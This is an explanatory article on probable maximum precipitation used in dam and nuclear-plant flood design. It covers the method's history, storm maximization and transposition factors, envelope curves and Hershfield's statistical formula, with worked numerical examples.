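# Probable Maximum Precipitation and Physical Upper Bounds on Hazards

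## What probable maximum precipitation is and why dams are built to it

Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is an estimate of the greatest depth of rain or snow that the atmosphere could produce over a given area in a given time. Engineers in the United States have used it since the 1940s as a safety standard for dams whose failure would kill people, and they later applied it to nuclear power plants. They enter the PMP into a model of the river basin to estimate the probable maximum flood (PMF), then design the dam's spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past the dam, to handle that flood. Similarly, meteorologists calculate the highest wind speed a hurricane could sustain, and seismologists estimate the largest earthquake a fault could produce.

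The method is used chiefly for earth dams above towns. Water running over the top of an earth embankment can wash it away, whereas masonry withstands overtopping better. In *Meteorological Estimation of Extreme Precipitation for Spillway Design Floods* (1967), a Weather Bureau review of American practice, Vance Myers wrote that such a dam must never be in danger of overtopping. *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024), a US National Academies review of the subject requested by the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), describes a failure caused by overtopping. In July 1977, about 11.8 inches of rain fell in eight hours at Johnstown, Pennsylvania. Water overtopped the Laurel Run Dam, and the dam's failure killed 40 people.

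An engineer cannot meet this requirement by looking up the worst flood on record. Myers pointed out that a reliable estimate of the rarest flows would need hundreds or thousands of years of measurements under an unchanging climate and river channel. On the Pecos River in Texas, his example, 53 years of measured floods gave no indication that one like the 1954 flood could occur. The Boston Society of Civil Engineers, which had the longest flood records in the country, some reaching back a century, concluded in 1942 that it was dubious even to say how rare the largest observed floods had been, and more dubious still to extrapolate beyond them. The storm that caused the Pecos flood did explain it, though, and that is the reason for starting from rain.

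### From the 1913 flood to federal practice

In March 1913 a flood on the Miami River and neighbouring rivers killed more than 600 people in Ohio, Indiana and other states. Dayton, Ohio, hired an engineer, Arthur Morgan, to prevent a repeat. That same year another engineer, Fuller, presented to the American Society of Civil Engineers what hydrologists regard as the first formula relating the size of a flood to its frequency. In the discussion of Fuller's paper, Morgan argued that engineers should in some cases work out the "maximum possible flood" from the greatest rainfall to be expected. Engineers now use both approaches to set standards for extreme floods.

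Morgan's staff at the Miami Conservancy District, a public body organized in 1915, collected records of extreme storms from around the country and mapped them onto their own basin. *Arthur Morgan Ushers in the Era of Engineered Flood Control* recounts that Morgan chose a design flow 40 percent above that of the 1913 flood. The District puts the resulting capacity at about 14 inches of rain in three days, which it describes as the greatest storm one can reasonably expect, though not the largest scientifically possible.

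The belief that a largest possible storm exists owes much to Robert Horton, the leading American hydrologist of his time. He built a conceptual model of thunderstorms from observations of cloudbursts and concluded from it that "there is a natural limitation to rain intensity for any duration" (quoted in *Cloudbursts and the upper tail of short-duration rainfall*, 2024). He also wrote that a small stream can no more produce a great Mississippi flood than a barnyard fowl can lay an egg a yard across. The Weather Bureau repeated this remark in 1960 and applied it to rain, according to the National Academies' history of the term PMP. Four years later, the meteorologist Gilman put the point mathematically in a handbook of hydrology. He argued that one can certainly name a depth that rainfall cannot exceed, so there must be a smallest such depth, which is the PMP.

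Gilman's inference is valid, but it doesn't show where the smallest bound lies. Knowing that a kilometre of rain can't fall in an hour doesn't help an engineer choose between 30 inches and 40. The National Academies went further in 2024 and found no compelling case yet, from either physics or statistics, for an upper bound on rainfall.

Such doubts had little influence in the 1930s, when new laws widened the federal role in flood control and the government was building dams as a remedy for the Depression. Faster dam building created a demand for spillway standards that were, in Myers' phrase, "consistent, safe, but not exaggerated". Engineers asked meteorologists whether they could find limiting rates of rainfall on a rational basis, and in 1937 the Weather Bureau set up a Hydrometeorology Section to do so. Two years later the Bureau said it aimed to find the storm that "cannot under any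 combination of meteorological factors be exceeded".

The section published its results as numbered Hydrometeorological Reports. The first 22 gave estimates for particular Army Corps of Engineers dams. Report No. 23, published in 1947, was the first to cover a whole region, the United States east of the 105th meridian, which runs past Denver. Regional estimates let engineers look up values quickly and treat dams in similar country similarly. In 1967 Myers reported that most large American dams of the previous 25 years had spillways designed for the flood from the PMP.

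### A limit of nature and the output of a procedure

Probable maximum precipitation (PMP) is, in theory, the "greatest depth of precipitation" that could physically fall within a set length of time over a storm area of a given size, at a particular place and time of year. This definition, the one in general use in the United States, dates from Hydrometeorological Report 52, which Hansen and colleagues published in 1982. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry, *Probable maximum precipitation*, uses nearly the same wording.

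A single place has many PMPs, so each of the conditions matters. Thunderstorms usually set the value for areas below about 1,000 square kilometres and durations under six hours, while larger and longer-lived weather systems set it for wider areas and longer durations. A 1959 glossary definition referred to a particular drainage basin. Three federal agencies agreed in 1982 to refer to storm area instead, because the precipitation the atmosphere can produce does not depend on watershed boundaries. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), whose manuals spread the method abroad, added in 2009 that its definition makes no allowance for long-term climatic trends.

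The word "probable" misleads many readers, since the calculation involves no probability. The Weather Bureau used the term "maximum possible precipitation" until the 1950s, when it changed the name because its data and its understanding of storms were too uncertain to justify "possible". It explained in 1960 that it had made the change "with no intention or implication of making the values any different".

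In addition to the definition based on physical possibility, the WMO's 1973 manual gave an "operational" one, in which PMP consists of the steps hydrometeorologists follow to get the answers they give engineers. The 1986 edition added that competent experts had judged these answers to have "virtually no risk of being exceeded". The term therefore covers both the theoretical PMP, which is the true limit if nature has one, and the operational PMP, which is the number the standard procedure yields. According to the National Academies, one of their earlier committees complained in 1994 that this "dual definition" had caused confusion and held back better methods.

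There are good reasons to think the two differ. One is that the procedure does not push every ingredient of a storm to its extreme. In 1966 the Weather Bureau acknowledged that moving storms without restriction and combining the highest values of wind, moisture and everything else would give unrealistic results. Its analysts therefore combined near-maximum values of one quantity with high, but not the highest, values of others. This is sensible engineering, but it rests on judgement. If the atmosphere can combine those extremes, the operational figure is too low to be the limit. The Bureau had admitted in 1947 that the laws limiting rainfall rates were "not completely known".

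Federal estimates of probable maximum precipitation for the eastern United States rose by 10 to 30 percent between 1947 and 1978, according to the National Academies. Since then, consultants working for several eastern states have produced values 20 to 60 percent below the federal ones. The estimates changed because analysts used different storm records and made different decisions about them, since a physical limit is unlikely to have risen and then fallen by that much within a lifetime.

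Practitioners have mostly known that storms can exceed PMP estimates. Myers defined PMP as the rainfall that yields a flood with "virtually no risk of being exceeded", and explained that he included "virtually" because nothing in life is completely safe. In Australian guidance from 2019, quoted by the National Academies, Nathan and Weinmann wrote more bluntly that one should not regard operational estimates as theoretical upper limits, since storms "may conceivably" exceed them. An engineer who accepts this will naturally ask how likely such a storm is, but the traditional method does not provide that probability.

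### Setting the standard by probability

The alternative is to choose a probability first and then find the rainfall or flood that corresponds to it. The annual exceedance probability (AEP) of a given rainfall depth is the chance that it is exceeded at least once in any one year. Its inverse is the return period, so an event with an AEP of 1 in 100 is called a "100-year" event. The National Weather Service's *Glossary* describes this inverse as a measure of the average time between years in which an exceedance happens. Because this is only an average, two 100-year floods can occur in successive years.

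A hazard curve plots the size of an event against its AEP. Fuller's formula of 1913 is about the simplest example. In Myers' notation,

Q_T = Q (1 + 0.8 log₁₀ T),

where Q is the average of a river's largest flood in each year, T is the return period in years, and Q_T is the flood with that return period. The table follows the curve outwards, well beyond the 1,000 years for which Fuller suggested it. The last column gives the chance of at least one larger flood during a dam's life of 100 years.

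| Return period (years) | AEP | Flood, as a multiple of the average annual flood | Chance of a larger flood in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1.8 | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3.4 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 4.2 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 5.8 | 0.01% |

On this curve, a spillway that can pass 2.6 times the average annual flood will face a flood too big for it in one year out of a hundred on average. A spillway built to the 10,000-year flood has a 0.9999 chance of getting through any single year without a larger flood. Its chance of getting through 100 years is 0.9999 to the 100th power, or about 0.99, which leaves about a 1 percent chance of at least one larger flood. This calculation assumes that the odds stay the same every year and that one year's weather doesn't affect the next.

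Fuller's curve also never levels off, because every tenfold increase in return period adds another 0.8 of the average annual flood. If rainfall has a true maximum, the real curve must level off somewhere. Otherwise, any design can fail, and the engineer can only choose how rarely. Nobody has 10,000 years of data from one river to settle this, and Myers warned that extrapolating even to Fuller's 1,000 years is uncertain.

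Modern curves at least show their uncertainty. The National Academies reproduce one that plots the highest levels of Lake Okeechobee in Florida. Analysts used observations for the common levels and simulated storms to extend the curve to rarer ones, with confidence limits around the best estimate. Analysts currently compute PMP without a probability or confidence limits.

Designing to the probable maximum precipitation (PMP) appeals to engineers because nobody has to decide how many failures are acceptable. The WMO argued in 1973 that applying the procedure across a region would bring near uniformity in "design, safety and cost", but the claim about safety looks weak. A National Research Council committee found in 1985 that nobody could determine the probability of a rainfall as large as the PMP, and that it probably differed from one part of the country to another. The National Academies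 cite rough assessments that put the annual exceedance probability of current estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, so two dams that meet the standard could differ a thousandfold in their risk.

In the United States, some federal agencies design to PMP and others to a stated probability, as Sankovich, England and Caldwell noted in *Need to Document Extreme Precipitation Events and Revisit PMP* (2012). For dams that threaten lives, many states require the full PMP, while Washington, Colorado and California use frequency estimates. Federal dam agencies have broadly moved to weighing probabilities and consequences together, and use PMP to check their hazard curves or to cap them at the extreme end. In 2019 the American Nuclear Society dropped PMP from its flood standard in favour of hazard curves, though the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses it in safety reviews. The National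 Academies now propose including a very low probability in the definition of PMP.

### The structures at stake

The US national inventory lists 91,750 dams, and regulators class 16,564 of them, about 18 percent, as high-hazard. This means that failure or faulty operation would probably kill someone downstream, not that the dam is in poor condition. Nearly 82 percent of these dams are earth embankments, the type most exposed to overtopping. Private owners hold 44 percent of them and local governments 32 percent. The high-hazard total has grown by about half since a count published by the Federal Emergency Management Agency in 2012, perhaps partly because of better data, but also because people build houses in once-empty valleys below dams. Myers saw a similar change in 1967, when engineers were already giving spillways of nearly PMP capacity to minor dams in forests that had begun to fill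 with summer visitors.

If each of the country's high-hazard dams had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of meeting a flood that destroyed it, between one and two would fail each year on average. The National Academies round this to two and think the public would probably not accept it. The actual record is much better, with very few failures caused by floods that exceeded the design criteria. For that reason, the National Academies call PMP a successful engineering standard, despite its scientific weaknesses. About 50 nuclear power plants also depend on PMP to plan for flooding from nearby rivers and from cloudbursts directly over the site. Many other countries use it, including Australia, China, India and the United Kingdom. In the United States, national work on the estimates ended in 1999, and some regions have had no update in more than 60 years.

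## How storms are maximized and transposed

Every traditional estimate of probable maximum precipitation (PMP) starts with the largest storms on record. Hydrometeorologists calculate how much more rain each storm would have dropped in the moistest air its season allows, and how much it would have dropped at other places where they judge it could have occurred. The storm that gives the greatest depth at a site determines the estimate there, although analysts then draw a smooth curve over the results. According to the National Academies, the basic equation has not changed since the 1940s.

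### Separating a storm's strength from its moisture

The depth of rain that a storm drops on one spot depends on four quantities:

P = E × w × q × D

Here P is the depth of rain, w the speed at which air rises in the storm, q the moisture in that air, D the duration, and E the precipitation efficiency, which is the share of the rising moisture that reaches the ground as rain. Rising air cools and its vapour condenses, so w times q gives the rate at which the storm supplies water. If each cubic metre of air holds 15 grams of vapour and rises at one metre per second, 15 grams of water pass upward through each square metre every second. With an efficiency of 1, the storm then produces 54 mm of rain an hour.

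The greatest possible P depends on how large each of the other terms can get. The engineer chooses the duration, and there are long records of moisture. Nobody measures efficiency directly, but it approaches 1 in the heaviest rainstorms and can briefly exceed 1 when winds carry in raindrops and ice from neighbouring parts of the cloud. The updraft was the difficult term, because the meteorologists who devised the method had no observations of it. Doppler radar can now measure it.

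They got round this by division. The equation rearranges to

E × w × D = P / q

so the observed rain divided by the observed moisture gives the combined effect of everything else in the storm, which meteorologists call its mechanism. They don't need to know the updraft speed. If one of the storms on record had the strongest mechanism possible for its duration, then multiplying that mechanism by the greatest possible moisture gives the greatest possible rain:

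PMP = P_observed × (q_maximum / q_observed)

This method works only if somebody has already recorded a storm with a nearly perfect mechanism, and if that mechanism doesn't depend on the moisture. Myers, whom the National Academies quote on the first condition, assumed that at least one storm in a large sample had a wind mechanism "very near the maximum that nature can be expected to produce". The second condition fails if moister air also rises faster, because raising the moisture q then raises the updraft speed w too, and the formula underestimates the rainfall.

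The equation is based on an idealized thunderstorm. Moist air flows in at the bottom, rises nearly to the tropopause, the top of the layer where weather happens, and flows out much drier. The moisture it loses falls as rain. The Weather Bureau tried a three-layer refinement in 1947 but kept the original. PMP developers worked closely with rain forecasters at the time, but according to the National Academies that connection generally ended in the early 1970s, and the model does not incorporate what forecasters have learned since.

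### Maximizing the storm where it fell

In practice, analysts measure moisture as precipitable water, the depth of water that would result if all the vapour in a column of air condensed. Few historical storms have measurements from inside the cloud, so analysts usually start from the dew point near the ground, the temperature to which air must cool before its vapour condenses. They treat the column above as saturated, which lets them work out its whole moisture content from that one temperature. The in-place maximization factor is then

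IPMF = PW_max / PW_storm

where PW_storm is the precipitable water during the storm and PW_max is the greatest value for the same location and season. Both refer to the storm's source of moisture, which may lie well upwind of the rain. The calculation counts only the vapour between the elevation of the storm centre and a height of 30,000 feet, about 9 km.

Suppose a storm near sea level dropped 500 mm of rain with a dew point of 21 °C. A saturated column with that dew point at its base contains about 57 mm of precipitable water. If the highest dew point for the place and season is 24 °C, the column could have contained about 74 mm. Multiplying the storm's rainfall by 74 / 57, or 1.30, gives a maximized rainfall of 649 mm.

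Analysts usually limit this factor to 1.5. For the storm in the example, the limit would apply once the maximum dew point passed about 25.6 °C. The limit is meant to prevent over-adjustment, but the National Academies found no clear justification for the particular value. The need for a limit also casts doubt on the method's assumption that rain increases in proportion to moisture, because if it did, a factor of 1.7 would be as trustworthy as a factor of 1.2.

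Estimating the storm's dew point takes judgment, and different analysts can reach different values from the same records. An analyst reconstructs the storm's track, looks for weather stations along it or upwind, and infers which air reached the storm just before the rain began. Near a coast there may be no stations upwind, so the analyst estimates the dew point from the sea surface temperature. If a second analyst in the example chose 22 °C, one degree higher than the first, the storm's precipitable water would be about 62 mm, the factor would fall to 1.19, and the maximized rain would fall by 8 percent to 597 mm.

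A surface dew point also suits some storms better than others. Thunderstorms and tropical cyclones draw their air from near the ground, so the surface dew point is a fair guide to the moisture in their updrafts. In a large winter storm or an atmospheric river (a long band of moist air flowing in from the ocean), the moist air may rise gradually over tens or hundreds of kilometres above cooler air, and the surface dew point is then a poor guide to the storm's moisture. Analysts can instead use computer reconstructions of the moisture aloft, but these are less accurate before satellite data became available around 1979, and considerably less accurate for the many storms in the American catalogue that occurred before regular balloon soundings began around 1948.

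The maximum dew point has a similar problem. Analysts look up the highest dew point for a date two weeks closer to the warm season, so they would maximize a storm of 16 April with the value for 30 April. Depending on the data, "highest" may mean the dew point with a 100-year return period, or a sea surface temperature two standard deviations above average, which about 2.3 percent of values exceed in a normal distribution. Neither is an upper bound on moisture, and it isn't obvious why the two kinds of data should have different standards. Papalexiou and Koutsoyiannis, hydrologists in Athens, argue that fundamental aspects of moisture maximization "may be flawed or illogical". Using historical dew points to set a physical limit is hard to defend, because a record shows only how moist the air has been so far.

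Better data could at least make the estimates repeatable. The National Academies recommend moisture maps from modern reanalyses, which combine past observations with a weather model to reconstruct conditions everywhere. *Maximum Precipitable Water for Estimating PMF*, a web page by the Australian consultancy HARC, describes such maps, which show the highest daily value at each place between 1950 and 2022. Two analysts who use the same map will start from the same number, although it is still only the highest value in 73 years.

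### Adjusting for the new site

A storm that moves to another site needs further factors, since the air there may be drier or the ground higher. The moisture transposition factor compares the maximum precipitable water at the two places:

MTF = PW_max at the new site / PW_max at the original site

The dew point and precipitable water are again those at the moisture source, which moves with the storm. If the highest dew point at the source's new location is 22 °C, the maximum precipitable water there is about 62 mm. The factor is 62 / 74, or 0.84, which reduces the storm's rainfall from 649 mm to 544 mm.

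If a mountain range stands between the new site and its moisture source, analysts also apply a barrier adjustment factor. They assume the range blocks all the vapour below its average height and none above it. About 17 mm of the 62 mm of precipitable water lies in the lowest kilometre, so 45 mm remains behind a ridge averaging 1,000 metres.

| Step | Precipitable water | Factor | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
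| Observed storm | 57 mm | | 500 mm |
| Maximize in place | 74 / 57 | 1.30 | 649 mm |
| Move to a drier site | 62 / 74 | 0.84 | 544 mm |
| Place behind a 1,000 m ridge | 45 / 62 | 0.73 | 395 mm |

The maximum for the original site, 74 mm, appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so it cancels, as does the 62 mm. (The cancellation fails if the 1.5 limit applies.) The final depth is 500 × 45 / 57, which depends only on the storm's own moisture and the moisture that can reach the new site. The subjective choice of storm dew point therefore matters more than it first appears, because an error in it carries through to every site to which an analyst moves the storm.

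The barrier calculation treats the vapour as fixed layers and assumes that the mountain range removes the lower ones, but real air mixes and changes as it crosses mountains. The calculation also ignores any hills on the storm's original track that may have dried the air and so already reduced the observed rain.

Mountains can add rain because wind that meets a slope has to rise. This orographic effect is the hardest part of transposition. A 1988 federal report on the Rocky Mountains introduced the storm separation method to handle it. Analysts estimate how much rain the storm would have produced without the terrain, then increase that amount to account for the terrain at the new site. The procedure is complicated, and the National Academies found that the reasoning behind it is poorly documented and its results are difficult to replicate.

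Consultants now mostly use a shortcut, the orographic transposition factor. They divide the 100-year rainfall at the new site by the 100-year rainfall at the old one, using NOAA's published rainfall frequency maps. If those depths were 250 mm and 200 mm, the factor would be 1.25. The calculation is easy to repeat, but besides terrain, the ratio also reflects moisture, the number of rain gauges and the statistical curve fitted to their data. An analyst who also applies a moisture factor may therefore count the same difference in moisture twice. Some recent studies use a broader version, the geographic transposition factor, which replaces the barrier factor and part of the moisture adjustment. They apply it even on flat ground, and nobody has independently validated it.

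The shortcut also assumes that the most extreme rain has the same geographical pattern as the 100-year rain. In the Upper Ohio Valley, for durations under a day, the 100-year rainfall is lower than in the surrounding area, but the PMP is higher. Either the frequency maps are a poor guide to extreme storms there, or the PMP map is wrong.

Revisions to PMP estimates in western states give some idea of how much the treatment of terrain can matter. In 1994, a new federal report replaced the 1966 estimates for the Pacific Northwest. According to the National Academies, the resulting changes in one-hour December PMP across 47 watersheds ranged from a 42 percent decrease to a 98 percent increase. A 2018 study of Colorado and New Mexico cut the 24-hour value in North Park, Colorado, by an average of 62 percent. Changes in the storm records and in other steps also contributed to these revisions.

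### Deciding where a storm could have happened

These factors apply only after someone has decided that the storm could occur at the new site. Analysts move storms to substitute space for time. A valley's worst storm may not occur for thousands of years, but if fifty valleys have much the same climate, one of them may have had such a storm within living memory. An analyst who can treat the fifty as interchangeable has far more storms to draw on, but has to judge how far the similarity extends.

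When Arthur Morgan's engineers planned flood protection for Dayton, they left out the storm that had produced by far the most rain in their collection. It had struck the eastern edge of the Blue Ridge Mountains in North Carolina in July 1916, and Morgan wrote that "such storms cannot cross the mountain barrier". The National Academies call the decision reasonable, but treat it as an early example of how much transposition depends on individual judgement.

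The same reasoning still shapes estimates across the eastern United States, chiefly through one storm, which brought extraordinary rain to the area around Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942. Hydrometeorological Report 51, the 1978 federal report for the region, allows this storm to be transposed within a strip about 1,000 miles long, from northern Alabama to central New York. The strip's eastern edge runs close to the western crest of the Appalachians, again because the report concluded that such storms don't cross the mountains. Over large parts of the East, the PMP for durations under a day depends strongly on whether a site falls inside this strip.

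Much depends on this one line on the map, which the National Academies consider plausible but found no compelling scientific argument for. Recent studies for eastern states have had to reconsider where the Smethport storm could be transposed, and consultants can reach different answers because there is no agreed test. This is one reason two competent teams can produce very different estimates for the same dam. Several recent studies also divide a state into fixed transposition zones and don't smooth the results between them, so the mapped values change abruptly at the zone boundaries.

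Analysts try to make these decisions less arbitrary by classifying storms. They usually distinguish general storms, which last a day or more and cover wide areas; local storms, which are intense and last six hours or less; and tropical storms. They then move each storm only to places where its type occurs. But the largest storms can be difficult to classify. In 2021 the remnants of Hurricane Ida brought rain comparable to PMP over periods of less than four hours to the northeastern United States. A meteorologist could plausibly call that storm tropical, extratropical or local, and the choice would affect the estimates everywhere analysts might then move it.

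### The storms that nobody recorded

The storm catalogue has large gaps. Its oldest part is the Miami Conservancy District's collection, which by 1936 held 283 storms in the eastern United States from 1891 to 1933. The Army Corps of Engineers added storms from other regions and in 1945 published its own catalogue, which PMP studies still rely on.

Many of the key measurements came from buckets and other containers that had stood in the open, rather than from rain gauges. Surveyors toured the area after a great storm and measured the water in them. At Smethport, where no standard gauge was in the affected area, a bucket survey gave more than 400 measurements, according to the National Academies. Surveyors also found extreme river flows and debris flows around Smethport, which would be hard to explain if the rainfall figures were badly exaggerated.

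The greater weakness is that storms were surveyed selectively. The US Geological Survey usually investigated when a flood had drawn public attention and there was money to pay for the work. It studied the May 1935 storm at D'Hanis, Texas, closely because people had died. Damage to railways prompted the study of the Smethport storm. Storms over empty country were less likely to enter the catalogue. Many of the Survey's records of extreme floods include little or no rainfall information, which implies that numerous storms of PMP size are missing. A 1980 comparison of PMP with the largest observed rains also suggested that short, small storms in the West were poorly sampled. Interest in surveying storms fell further after the federal dam-building programme ended in the early 1980s.

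Storms missing from the record tend to make PMP estimates too low. The estimate at a site comes from the largest adjusted storm, so adding a missing storm can raise it or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. An exaggerated measurement tends to make the estimate too high. Because one storm sets the value, errors in that storm's data aren't averaged out.

Weather radar has filled some of the gaps in storm records over the past 25 years because it covers places with no gauges or witnesses. A radar estimate of the storm of 27 June 1995 near Rapidan, Virginia, now controls PMP there for short durations and small areas. Analysts estimate rainfall from the strength of the returned radar signal, but this conversion can be badly off in extreme storms. They still need ground measurements to correct it, and volunteers with rain gauges now supply many of them.

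### Whether moister air makes a stronger storm

The method changes only a storm's moisture and treats its strength as fixed. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because condensing vapour releases heat, which makes the air more buoyant, so it rises faster. More moisture can therefore strengthen the updraft, which draws in more moist air from the surroundings.

Observations of the 1947 storm at Holt, Missouri, one of the short, small storms that matter for PMP, showed that it surged in strength when more moisture flowed in. Computer simulations that alter the moisture in intense storms typically find that rainfall does not increase linearly with moisture. The National Academies report that such studies have not found the linear relationship that the formula assumes.

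More moisture does not always increase a particular storm's rainfall, though. Rain that evaporates as it falls leaves a pool of cold air on the ground, and new cloud forms where warm air rises over the front edge of this pool. The heaviest rain falls when that edge stays in one place. A slight change in moisture could change the supply of cold air and set the edge moving, which would spread the rain over a wider area. A possible defense of the method is that moisture and storm mechanism need to be independent only on average, not within each storm, so that the strongest mechanisms are no more common in moist air than in dry air.

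Studies of many storms together test this weaker claim. The air's capacity for water vapour grows by about 7 percent per degree Celsius. If moisture had no effect on storm strength, extreme rain should grow at about the same rate. Observations roughly agree for rain over a day or longer, but for shorter periods the largest rain of each year grows faster. One comparison of yearly extremes with seasonal dew points found about 12 percent per degree, and modelling studies find 10 to 14 percent for hourly rain. The National Academies conclude that one-hour extremes increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as moisture.

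The resulting error in PMP may be smaller than that ratio suggests. The method uses the water in an entire saturated column, which grows by about 9 percent per degree of dew point because the upper part of the column warms more than the base. Over the three degrees of the worked example, the conventional factor adds 30 percent to the rain, whereas growth of 10 to 14 percent per degree would add between 33 and 48 percent. The conventional factor would be only slightly low at the bottom of that range but more than a tenth too low at the top. The 10 to 14 percent rates were observed in ordinary yearly extremes, and nobody knows how well they apply to storms as large as PMP.

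The assumption therefore seems acceptable for a large dam threatened by three days of rain over a wide basin. It is weakest for a cloudburst over a small catchment or a nuclear plant, where the method probably underestimates the rainfall.

### How far the estimate could move

Because the procedure multiplies several uncertain numbers, small errors can compound. If corrections raised each of four factors by 9 percent, the PMP would rise by 41 percent. In *Uncertainty analysis for Probable Maximum Precipitation estimates*, Micovic, Schaefer and Taylor (2015) studied this problem for the basin above La Joie Dam in British Columbia. They believed theirs was the first full analysis of it for a PMP derived from meteorology.

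Wherever the derivation required judgement, Micovic and colleagues replaced the analyst's single value with a set of possible values and a probability for each. A Monte Carlo calculation then drew one value at random for every step, computed the PMP, and repeated the process many times to produce a range of estimates to compare with the official figure. For La Joie, the PMP could be more than 40 percent higher than the single value in common use. The researchers concluded that engineers should always receive a range.

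The National Academies object that the width of such a PMP range depends on how much uncertainty the experts assigned to each step at the outset, unlike the margin of error in an opinion poll, which shrinks as more people answer. The range is also sensitive to the most extreme values the experts were willing to consider, and it is unclear what a 95 percent interval would mean for a quantity that is supposed to be an upper limit.

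The calculation is still useful despite this objection. An engineer can use it to see which judgements matter most and how much they could change the estimate, and a possible increase of 40 percent is serious for a spillway. But the range does not include the uncertainty that comes from having so few great storms to work with. If every expert agreed on how to treat every storm, the range would shrink to zero even though the catalogue would still be just as short.

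## Envelope curves and Hershfield's statistical method

After maximizing and transposing the recorded storms, analysts have a rainfall depth for each duration, storm area and location. For some of these combinations, the record includes no extreme storm. Envelopment, the last step of the traditional method, is meant to prevent these gaps from causing low estimates. The analyst draws a smooth curve along the largest depths, with none above it, and reads the PMP from the curve.

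Suppose the largest adjusted depths at one point are 300 mm in 6 hours, 330 mm in 12, 480 mm in 24 and 560 mm in 48. If these were true limits, a storm that had reached the 6-hour limit could add only 30 mm in the next six hours, but another 150 mm in the twelve after that. More likely, the 12-hour value is too low because nobody has recorded a great storm of that duration. A smooth curve through the other three values gives about 390 mm at 12 hours, so envelopment raises the 12-hour estimate by 60 mm, or 18 percent.

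Analysts do the same across storm areas, then smooth the results from one map point to the next. The National Academies cite a 1980 report by Ho and Riedel, which held that maximized and transposed storms typically set only a lower bound on the PMP at each point. Federal analysts used envelopment from their first basin studies onward. In California and the Pacific Northwest, they applied it to the ratio of rain to moisture, the method's proxy for storm strength, and treated the effect of mountains separately.

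Consultants' statewide studies for Nebraska and Ohio kept the step of drawing curves across durations and areas, but the 2013 Arizona study left it out. So did later studies for Virginia, Texas, Pennsylvania, Colorado, New Mexico and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that runs dams. The National Academies found that, besides changing abruptly at the edges of transposition zones, these studies' estimates were lower in some places because the step was omitted. This may explain part of the gap between the consultants' values and the older federal ones. The review board for the Tennessee Valley study suggested centring transposed storms on larger areas rather than single map points, which would restore some of the smoothing.

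The case for envelopment is strongest where the catalogue contains few storms, because without it, analysts treat storms missing from the catalogue as impossible. However, no formal rule sets how far above the data the curve should run, so two analysts can draw it differently. The procedure's definition has hardly changed since 1973, and the National Academies conclude that the procedure lacks an adequate basis in either storm physics or statistics.

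### The world-record curve

An envelope can also cover the whole world. In 1950 Jennings published a summary of the largest rainfalls measured at single points over different durations, and researchers who studied such records found that they grow roughly with the square root of duration. A National Research Council report of 1994 included this version, which the National Academies describe as an apparent upper bound:

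R = 16.4 × D^0.48

R is the rainfall in inches and D is the duration in hours. Because the exponent is slightly below one half, a period four times as long allows a little less than twice the rain. The table compares the curve with the official records published by the WMO (2025).

| Duration | Curve (inches) | Curve (mm) | Official record (mm) | Record as share of curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 16.4 | 417 | 305 | 73% |
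| 12 hours | 54.1 | 1,373 | 1,144 | 83% |
| 24 hours | 75.4 | 1,915 | 1,825 | 95% |
| 48 hours | 105.2 | 2,671 | 2,493 | 93% |
| 72 hours | 127.8 | 3,245 | 3,930 | 121% |

The three-day record, set by a 2007 storm on the island of La Réunion, is well above the curve. At shorter durations, the comparison depends on which measurements one accepts. The National Weather Service also lists 381 mm in an hour at Smethport and 401 mm in an hour in Inner Mongolia, though it marks the second as questionable. Another doubtful Inner Mongolian measurement, 1,400 mm in ten hours in 1977, would exceed the curve by 11 percent.

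According to the National Academies, some hydrologists have found envelope curves compelling evidence that rainfall has a limit. Their view is understandable, because the formula works far outside the durations in the table. Over 12 months it gives about 32.5 metres, and the record, from Cherrapunji in India, is about 26.5 metres. But this regularity may only reflect how rain accumulates over time. Envelope curves are also drawn above past records, so those records would fall below the curve whether or not rainfall has a limit.

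The curve is also little help in designing a dam, because it gives the same 24-hour value, 75 inches, for Ohio as for La Réunion, where tropical cyclones run into steep mountains. An engineer needs a figure for one place, and often has only a few decades of readings from one gauge.

### Hershfield's method

The hydrologist D. M. Hershfield proposed a way to get such a figure in *Estimating the Probable Maximum Precipitation* (1961). He pooled records from different climates by comparing each gauge's largest rainfall with the usual variation at that gauge. His formula is

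PMP = mean + K × standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are those of the rainfall on the wettest day of each year at the site. K is the number of standard deviations by which the PMP exceeds the mean.

To choose K, Hershfield calculated how far the largest observation was above the mean at each of 2,645 stations, about 90 percent of them in the United States. The stations had about 95,000 station-years of data in total, a station-year being one year of readings at one gauge. The calculated values ranged from 1 to just under 15, so he set K at 15. Salas, Gavilán and colleagues (2014) report in *Uncertainty of the PMP and PMF* that only four stations had values between 13 and 14.5.

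Hershfield's method repeats two steps of the storm-based method without the meteorology. Applying a K from one station to another is a form of transposition, and choosing a K above all the observed values is a form of envelopment. Hershfield wrote in 1965 that enveloping K "serves a transposition purpose".

By then Hershfield had dropped the single value of 15 for K because he found it too high for places with heavy rainfall, too low for arid ones, and too high for durations under 24 hours. In a dry region most years bring no large storm, so a rare one can be many standard deviations above the mean annual maximum. An exceptional storm at a wet station is fewer standard deviations above the mean, because even ordinary years there have large maxima. Hershfield therefore drew a chart that gives K, between 5 and 20, according to the storm duration and the mean.

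The National Observatory of Athens recorded its wettest day of each year from 1860 to 1995. The mean was 47.9 mm, the standard deviation 21.7 mm and the largest value 150.8 mm. With the original K the calculation is

47.9 + 15 × 21.7 = 373 mm

For a mean this low, the 1965 chart gives a K of 17.2, which raises the PMP to 421 mm, about 2.8 times the rainfall on the wettest day in 136 years. Because K multiplies the standard deviation, the estimate would have been 37 mm, or about 9 percent, higher if the engineers had overestimated the standard deviation by 10 percent.

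A full application also needs three corrections. The first is for outliers, because one huge storm in a short record inflates the mean and standard deviation used to judge it. The second is for the length of the record. The third is for gauges read once a day, which can split a 24-hour storm between two readings.

Without some correction for outliers, Hershfield would have found a much smaller K and published much lower estimates. In repeated simulations of 2,645 artificial records, the largest K was about 18 when calculated from the true mean and standard deviation, about 19 with Hershfield's corrections, and only about 7 with uncorrected statistics.

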